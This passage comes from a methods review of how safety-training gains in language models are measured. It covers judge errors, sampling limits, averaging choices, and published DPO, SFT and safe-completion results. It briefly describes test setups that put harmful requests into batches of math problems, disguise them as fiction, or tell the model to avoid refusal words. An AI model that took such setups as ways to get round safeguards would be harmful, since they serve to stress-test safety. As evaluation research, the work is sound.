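Even the corrected factor is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for one failure in 218 runs is about 0.01% to 2.5%, so the factor could be anywhere from about 40 to 8,000. Menezes and colleagues don't classify one of the other five flagged answers, and if it was harmful too, the factor halves. They read only the answers that the automatic check had flagged, so an answer that opened with a refusal and then complied could have gone unnoticed among the other 212. They also apparently didn't read the answers from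 before training in the same way, so some of those 98% may have been useless rather than harmful.

A language model used as a judge can also refuse to score answers. In a separate test by Menezes and colleagues, the judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer was. The software silently left these items out, so the averages covered only four. If a judge tends to refuse when an answer is especially harmful, the measured harm probability will be too low. Menezes and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang in which rewording the judge's instructions changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

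False alarms matter more when each request is sampled many times. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. Olmo-3-7B's figure was only 17.9%, so the judge in that experiment was probably more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's refusals. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000. The rate could be higher for other models, which phrase their refusals differently.

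In importance sampling, a single false positive from the judge can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the tested model has a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ and refuses otherwise, while the proposal refuses half the time. Refusals then have an average weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for harmful answers, so one refusal wrongly flagged as harmful counts as much as about 10,000 harmful answers. In a run of 500 samples, that error would raise the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.41%.

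When harm is rare, a researcher can often read every flagged answer, or at least those with the largest weights. This removes most false alarms. Finding harmful answers that the judge missed is harder, because they may be scattered among thousands of correctly labeled refusals. If a researcher reads a random sample of 300 unflagged answers and finds no harm, the 3/n rule implies only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged answers are harmful.

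### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually summarize the probabilities of harmful responses to many prompts in a single number. Suppose two requests each have a 0.5 probability of a harmful response before safety training, and training lowers one to 0.1 and the other to 10⁻¹⁰. The overall reduction then depends heavily on how researchers combine the probabilities.

| Summary | Before | After | Reduction factor | Question it answers |
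|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | How many harmful answers will users get if both requests are equally common? |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 158,000 | By what factor does the harm probability of a typical request fall? |
| Highest harm probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | How safe is the model on its worst request? |
| Share of requests with a harmful answer in 100 tries | 100% | 50% | 2 | How often does a persistent user succeed? |

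The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the prompts on which training worked worst. If further training lowered the second request's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, the mean would still be 0.05. The geometric mean, which comes from averaging log-probabilities, would fall by another factor of 100,000, although no user would notice the difference. The geometric mean is useful for studying how training affects different prompts, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a model will cause. The average of the two reduction factors themselves, 2.5 billion, has no obvious use.

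To predict harm in actual use, the arithmetic mean has to weight each request by how often users send it. Test sets generally don't do this. If the first request in the example made up 99% of harmful traffic, the weighted mean would fall by a factor of five, from 0.5 to 0.099. If it made up 1%, the mean would fall by a factor of 500.

Estimating rare answers from a limited number of samples is a particular problem for the geometric mean, which is zero if the estimate for any single prompt is zero. With 100 samples per prompt, the second request would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. Replacing its estimate with the upper bound of 3/100 gives a reduction factor of about 9. With 10,000 samples, the bound is 3/10,000 and the factor rises to about 91. Leaving the prompt out gives a factor of 5, because only the prompt on which training worked least well remains. The arithmetic mean,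 which is 0.05 if the zero stays in, depends much less on how the zero is handled.

The best way to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts also depends on the summary. For the arithmetic mean, one answer to each of 10,000 prompts is usually better than 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, because a small set of prompts may by chance be unusually easy or hard. The other summaries in the table require an estimate for each prompt, so they require many samples per prompt.

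Angell and colleagues also used estimates for individual prompts to predict the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of prompts have a harm probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be above 0.1. They tested this on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same original request probably ended up in both parts. Predicting the worst case for requests on new topics is likely to be harder.

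## Why published reductions differ by orders of magnitude

Depending on the choices described so far, the same change in the same model can produce almost any reduction factor, as the earlier example with two harmful answers shows. Safety training lowers the probability of answer A from 0.09 to 0.00009 and that of answer B from 0.01 to 0.005, and no other harmful answer matters.

### One pair of models, ten results

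| Reported quantity | Before | After | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability | 10% | 0.51% | 19.6 |
| Likelihood of A | 0.09 | 0.00009 | 1,000 |
| Per-token probability of A, if A has 100 tokens | 0.976 | 0.911 | 1.07 |
| Average log-ratio, harmful answers from the reference model | | | 537 |
| Average log-ratio, harmful answers from the safety-trained model | | | 2.2 |
| Harm probability, starting from the base model | 2% | 0.51% | 3.9 |
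| Harmful greedy answers | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Chance of a harmful answer in 100 tries | almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Answers flagged by a judge with 1% false alarms | 10.9% | 1.5% | 7.2 |
| Likelihood of a text from an outside source | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of answers A and B. Measuring only the likelihood of A overstates the reduction, because B accounts for nearly all the harm that remains. Averaging A's fall of 6.9 nats over 100 tokens turns a 1,000-fold reduction into a factor of 1.07 per token. Of the two average log-ratios, the first overstates the reduction because its sample is mostly A, and the second understates it because its sample is mostly B.

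The factor of 3.9 assumes that the base model gave harmful answers 2% of the time, and that fine-tuning for helpfulness raised this to 10% before safety training. Greedy decoding shows no change if the model's most likely tokens lead to a refusal both before and after safety training. A user who tries 100 times almost always gets a harmful answer before safety training, and still has a 40% chance of getting one afterwards. False alarms make up two-thirds of the answers the judge flags after training, which hides part of the improvement. The outside text has the largest factor in the table, but it was so improbable before training that reducing its probability further has no practical effect.

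### Results from scored texts

Published studies that score fixed texts report by far the largest reductions. Most of them track the scores during DPO, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares a finished model with its base model. It plots the log-probability of one answer under the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In that answer, an assistant that has been asked what it wants wishes it could kill dangerous people.

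The instruction-trained model gave the answer a much lower probability than the pretrained model did, and the gap widened as the text became more unethical. Scoring only the first few words would have missed much of the drop. But the two models differ by everything the developer did after pretraining, so the plot can't show how much of the drop comes from safety training.

The next table compares this result with three from earlier sections. Reductions are in orders of magnitude. A dash marks a detail that the study doesn't give alongside its result, though an appendix or published code may include it. Scoring a text doesn't involve decoding settings or judges, so they matter only for the last column.

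| Study | Fall in likelihood | Text source | Normalization | Reference model | Template | Harmful answers when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, DPO | 116 (1.4 per token) | Unsafe responses from held-out data | Per token, positions 20–100 | Released models without their safeguards | — | About 85% to 23.5% |
| Mouiche and Bahi, DPO | 11.4 | Rejected responses, not all harmful | Whole text | SFT checkpoint | — | — |
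| Menezes and colleagues, DPO | 0.8 | The model's own harmful answers | Whole text | Model before DPO | — | No refusals in 16 requests |
| Giordani, all training after pretraining | Plot only | One answer from an earlier study | Whole text | Base model | — | — |

Normalization doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. Kumar and colleagues scored 81 tokens of each text. If the responses in the other study were also 81 tokens long, their likelihood fell by about 0.33 nats per token, a tenth of the 3.3 nats that Kumar and colleagues found. This tenfold difference could come from the models, the training data or the strength of the training, which all differ between the two studies.

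Neither of the two studies that also sampled answers found a similar change in behavior.

### Results from counted answers

Studies that count harmful answers report much smaller factors, partly because their tests are small. If a researcher collects one answer to each of 100 requests, the lowest rate above zero is 1%, so the factor is at most 100, or undefined if the trained model gives no harmful answers.

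*Safety in Batches* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came close to this limit in a study of *batch prompting*, which puts several questions into one prompt to save computation. Llama-3.1-8B, as released, gave harmful answers to 2% of 100 harmful requests when it received them one at a time, and to 55% when each request came with eleven harmless math problems. The rate rose with the number of questions, but the batch prompt also told the model not to use common refusal words, which may account for part of the increase.

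The researchers then trained the model with DPO on 500 batches, each with one harmful question. Averaged over the possible positions of that question, the rate of harmful answers fell from 41.3% to 0.5%, a factor of 83. In the setting where the rate had been 55%, the trained model gave no harmful answers in 100 requests. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so it shows only that the rate fell by a factor of at least 18.

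The 83-fold reduction applies to batches. With single requests, the model started at 2%, so the same 100 requests could hardly have shown an improvement.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports far smaller reductions because it compares two kinds of safety training. One kind teaches a model either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seems to intend. The other, *safe-completion* training, rewards each answer with its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, so a model can earn a good reward for a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details.

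"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" reports a controlled experiment with two models that were meant to differ only in the kind of safety training. Human reviewers rated the models' answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They judged 13% of answers unsafe with refusal training and 10% with safe completions, a factor of 1.3. The paper describes this as matching the refusal model's safety, not as a clear improvement. For two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the unsafe shares were 15% and 10%, a factor of 1.5.

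We can learn little from these factors about how much safety training achieves compared with none. They also depend on how bad an answer has to be to count as unsafe. The reviewers rated answers on a four-point scale, and the two lowest ratings count as unsafe in the figures above. If only the lowest rating counts, the factors rise to 1.5 for the controlled pair and 2 for the released models.

In a separate test on biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a reduction by a factor of 2.9. Among all answers, the reduction factor for moderately or highly harmful ones is 2.9 times the reduction factor for unsafe ones.

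*Don't Command, Cultivate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B at the start of training, after SFT and again after DPO. Each time, the model received 210 harmful requests disguised as fiction, research or other innocent tasks, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The published shares correspond to 49 unsafe answers at the start, 20 after SFT and 10 after DPO. DPO therefore reduced unsafe answers by a factor of 2 from the SFT checkpoint, and the two stages together reduced them by a factor of 4.9.

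The next table also includes *How I Aligned Your Model*, which trained models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. It used SFT on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, followed by DPO on the model's own responses. Dashes have the same meaning as before. No row has an entry for text source or normalization, because the models wrote the answers themselves and the researchers counted whole answers.

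| Study and training | Harmful answers | Orders of magnitude | Model "before" | Requests and template | Decoding | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menezes and colleagues, SFT | 98% to 2.8%, or 0.46% after a manual check | 1.6 or 2.3 | Model after general SFT | 218 harmful requests, Alpaca-style format | — | Automatic refusal check |
| Kim and colleagues, DPO | 41.3% to 0.5% | 1.9 | Released Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful requests in batches of 12 questions | Greedy | Majority of three classifiers |
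| *How I Aligned Your Model*, SFT and DPO | 14.2% to 1.5% | 1.0 | Base version of Apertus-8B | 200 requests, varied and translated into 60 languages; template — | Greedy | One language model |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, SFT and DPO | 23.3% to 4.8% | 0.7 | Llama3-8B | 210 disguised requests; template — | — | GPT-4 |
| Yuan and colleagues, released models | 15% to 10% | 0.2 | o3 | 2,000 user prompts; template — | — | Three to five people per comparison |
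| Yuan and colleagues, controlled pair | 13% to 10% | 0.1 | Similar model trained to refuse | 2,000 user prompts; template — | — | Three to five people per comparison |
| Razin and colleagues, DPO | 25.6% to 66.6% (non-refusals) | −0.4 | Released Llama-3-8B | Training requests; template — | — | Model that labels refusals |

The published results range from a 2.6-fold increase in the likelihood of harmful responses to a reduction of about 210-fold. The largest reduction comes from the study whose starting model had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Most of the other studies started with models that already had some safety training, so they had less room to improve.

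### One recipe on four tests

The choice of test and starting model can matter this much even within one study. *How I Aligned Your Model* applied the same recipe to the base version of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, and to the released chat version. The table gives the results on four tests, the last two of which use their own judges. Lower numbers are safer.

| Test | From the base version | Factor | From the chat version | Factor |
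|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, multilingual | 14.2 to 1.5 | 9.5 | 10.3 to 1.4 | 7.4 |
| WildGuardMix, multilingual | 3.1 to 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.5 to 0.5 | 21 |
| AyaRT | 12.2 to 0.1 | 122 | 0.7 to 0.1 | 7 |
| PolyTox | 45.9 to 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 0.8 |

On the first three tests, the two models are almost equally safe after training, but their reduction factors differ by up to 17 times because their rates of harmful responses were different before training. The base version's factor ranges from 6.2 to 122 depending on the test. The 122 is uncertain because the rate after training was rounded to 0.1. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, which puts the factor between about 81 and 244.

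The same study also trained Llama-3.1-8B. On HarmBench, SFT lowered the model's rate of harmful answers from 15.9% to 1.7%, and the rate was 2.0% after DPO. The whole recipe therefore reduced harmful answers eightfold compared with the released model, but DPO made them slightly more common compared with the SFT checkpoint.

### Differences that come from measurement

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together allow a meaningful comparison of these rates from different tests. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The argument applies equally to rates before and after training.

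Comparing a rate for single answers with a rate for the best of many attempts fails the first condition. When researchers put 100 harmful requests to a model at different temperatures, the average success rate for single answers stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities for individual requests became much more varied.

Variation in harm probability across requests matters when users try repeatedly. Suppose one model always answers 10% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another has a 10% chance of answering each one. Both have an average harm probability of 10%. After 50 attempts per request, the first model has still answered 10% of the requests, and the second has answered 99.5%.

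The second condition fails if the judge makes different errors on the two models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that the differences between common judges varied considerably across four models derived from Mistral-7B. The versions of a model before and after safety training are also closely related, so a judge's errors on them may not cancel out. The same paper notes that studies cut off answers at different lengths, which can also change the measured rate of harmful responses.

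*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that when a test includes attempts to trick the model, their success rate depends on the evaluation method, the attack's settings and the model's configuration. A fall in the rate therefore measures the effect of training only if all three stay the same.

### Differences that are real

Some differences remain even when the measurement is the same. Kim and colleagues trained the same Llama model with SFT and with DPO on the same kind of batches and gave both versions the same test. SFT lowered the rate of harmful answers from 41.3% to 23.8%, a factor of 1.7, while DPO lowered it by a factor of 83. They stopped SFT after six passes through the data and DPO after two, so the amount of training differed, but DPO clearly worked better here.

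The training data can matter as much as the method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on Llama3-8B with two kinds of answers. Training on the direct answers that came with their dataset barely lowered the share of unsafe responses, from 23.3% to 22.4%, while training on answers that first analyzed the request step by step lowered it to 9.5%. But for Qwen-7B, the step-by-step answers worked less well, leaving 39.1% of responses unsafe compared with 31.0% for the direct ones.

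A small test can make differences between datasets look larger than they are. Menezes and colleagues varied the share of general examples in their safety data from 10% to 60%, kept the rest of the recipe fixed, and tested each resulting model on 16 harmful requests. The model refused all 16 at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, and failed to refuse one, two and one at 40%, 50% and 60%. If it had refused none before training, the reduction factors would be undefined for the first three mixtures and 16, 8 and 16 for the other three, with a single response making the difference between 8 and 16.

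The same recipe also reduces harmful responses by different factors in different models. *How I Aligned Your Model* trained four released chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their reduction factors on HarmBench were 1.8, 7.4, 7.4 and 8.0. Apertus-v1.5-8B had the lowest factor. Its harmful response rate fell from 2.3% to 1.3%, the lowest final rate of the four. It had less harmful behavior to remove, so its small factor doesn't mean the training failed.

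There is much less evidence on model size. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO runs, rejected responses lost less log-likelihood in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a small one. But they lost far less still in LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size as the larger Qwen model, so model family matters too. A few models aren't enough to isolate the effect of size.

### Comparisons that mix the two

Several comparisons can't isolate the effect of safety training. The move from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking changed the model's architecture, training data and general ability along with its safety training. The controlled pair avoids this problem, but its models resemble o4-mini, so subtracting its factor of 1.3 from the released models' 1.5, or dividing 1.5 by 1.3, doesn't show how much safe completions contributed to GPT-5.

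The two DPO results are even harder to compare. Kim and colleagues found an 83-fold reduction, while Menezes and colleagues found no change. Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that already refused harmful requests when they came alone, and took their training responses from existing datasets. Menezes and colleagues used a much smaller model that usually complied, and trained it on its own responses. The first model may only have had to extend its refusals to a new format, while the second had to learn to refuse. That seems the most likely explanation, but it needs testing because the two studies also differ in language, requests and judge.

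The factor of 83 comes from comparing a model before and after training against one specific weakness, while the factor of 1.3 comes from comparing two models, with equal amounts of safety training, on a broad sample of users' prompts, many of them harmless or ambiguous. The tables therefore also don't show that DPO on an open model works better than OpenAI's safe-completion training.

The text scores and the counted answers can't be put on one scale either. Mouiche and Bahi don't report how often their models gave harmful answers, and Kim and colleagues don't report how the likelihood of particular harmful texts changed. Kumar and colleagues report both kinds of result, but for different prompts.

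### What a study has to report

To convert one study's figure into another's, a reader needs at least these details:

1. **The models.** The exact checkpoints before and after, and all the training between them.
2. **The prompts.** Every request as the model received it, including the template and any system prompt.
3. **The decoding settings.** The temperature, any cutoff such as top-p, and the maximum length of an answer.
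4. **The counts.** The number of answers and of harmful answers for each request and each model. With several answers per request, a reader can estimate the other averages and the chance of harm in repeated attempts.
5. **The judge.** Its instructions, the threshold for harm, and its error rates on answers from both models.
6. **The scored texts, if any.** Their source, their lengths in tokens, and the summed log-probability of each text under both models.

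From the last item alone, a reader can compute per-token averages. If the texts are a random sample of the reference model's harmful answers, the reader can also estimate the reduction in harm probability. If the texts were sampled from another model, that estimate also requires their probabilities under that model. Texts written by people have no known sampling probabilities, so their scores can't be converted into a harm probability.
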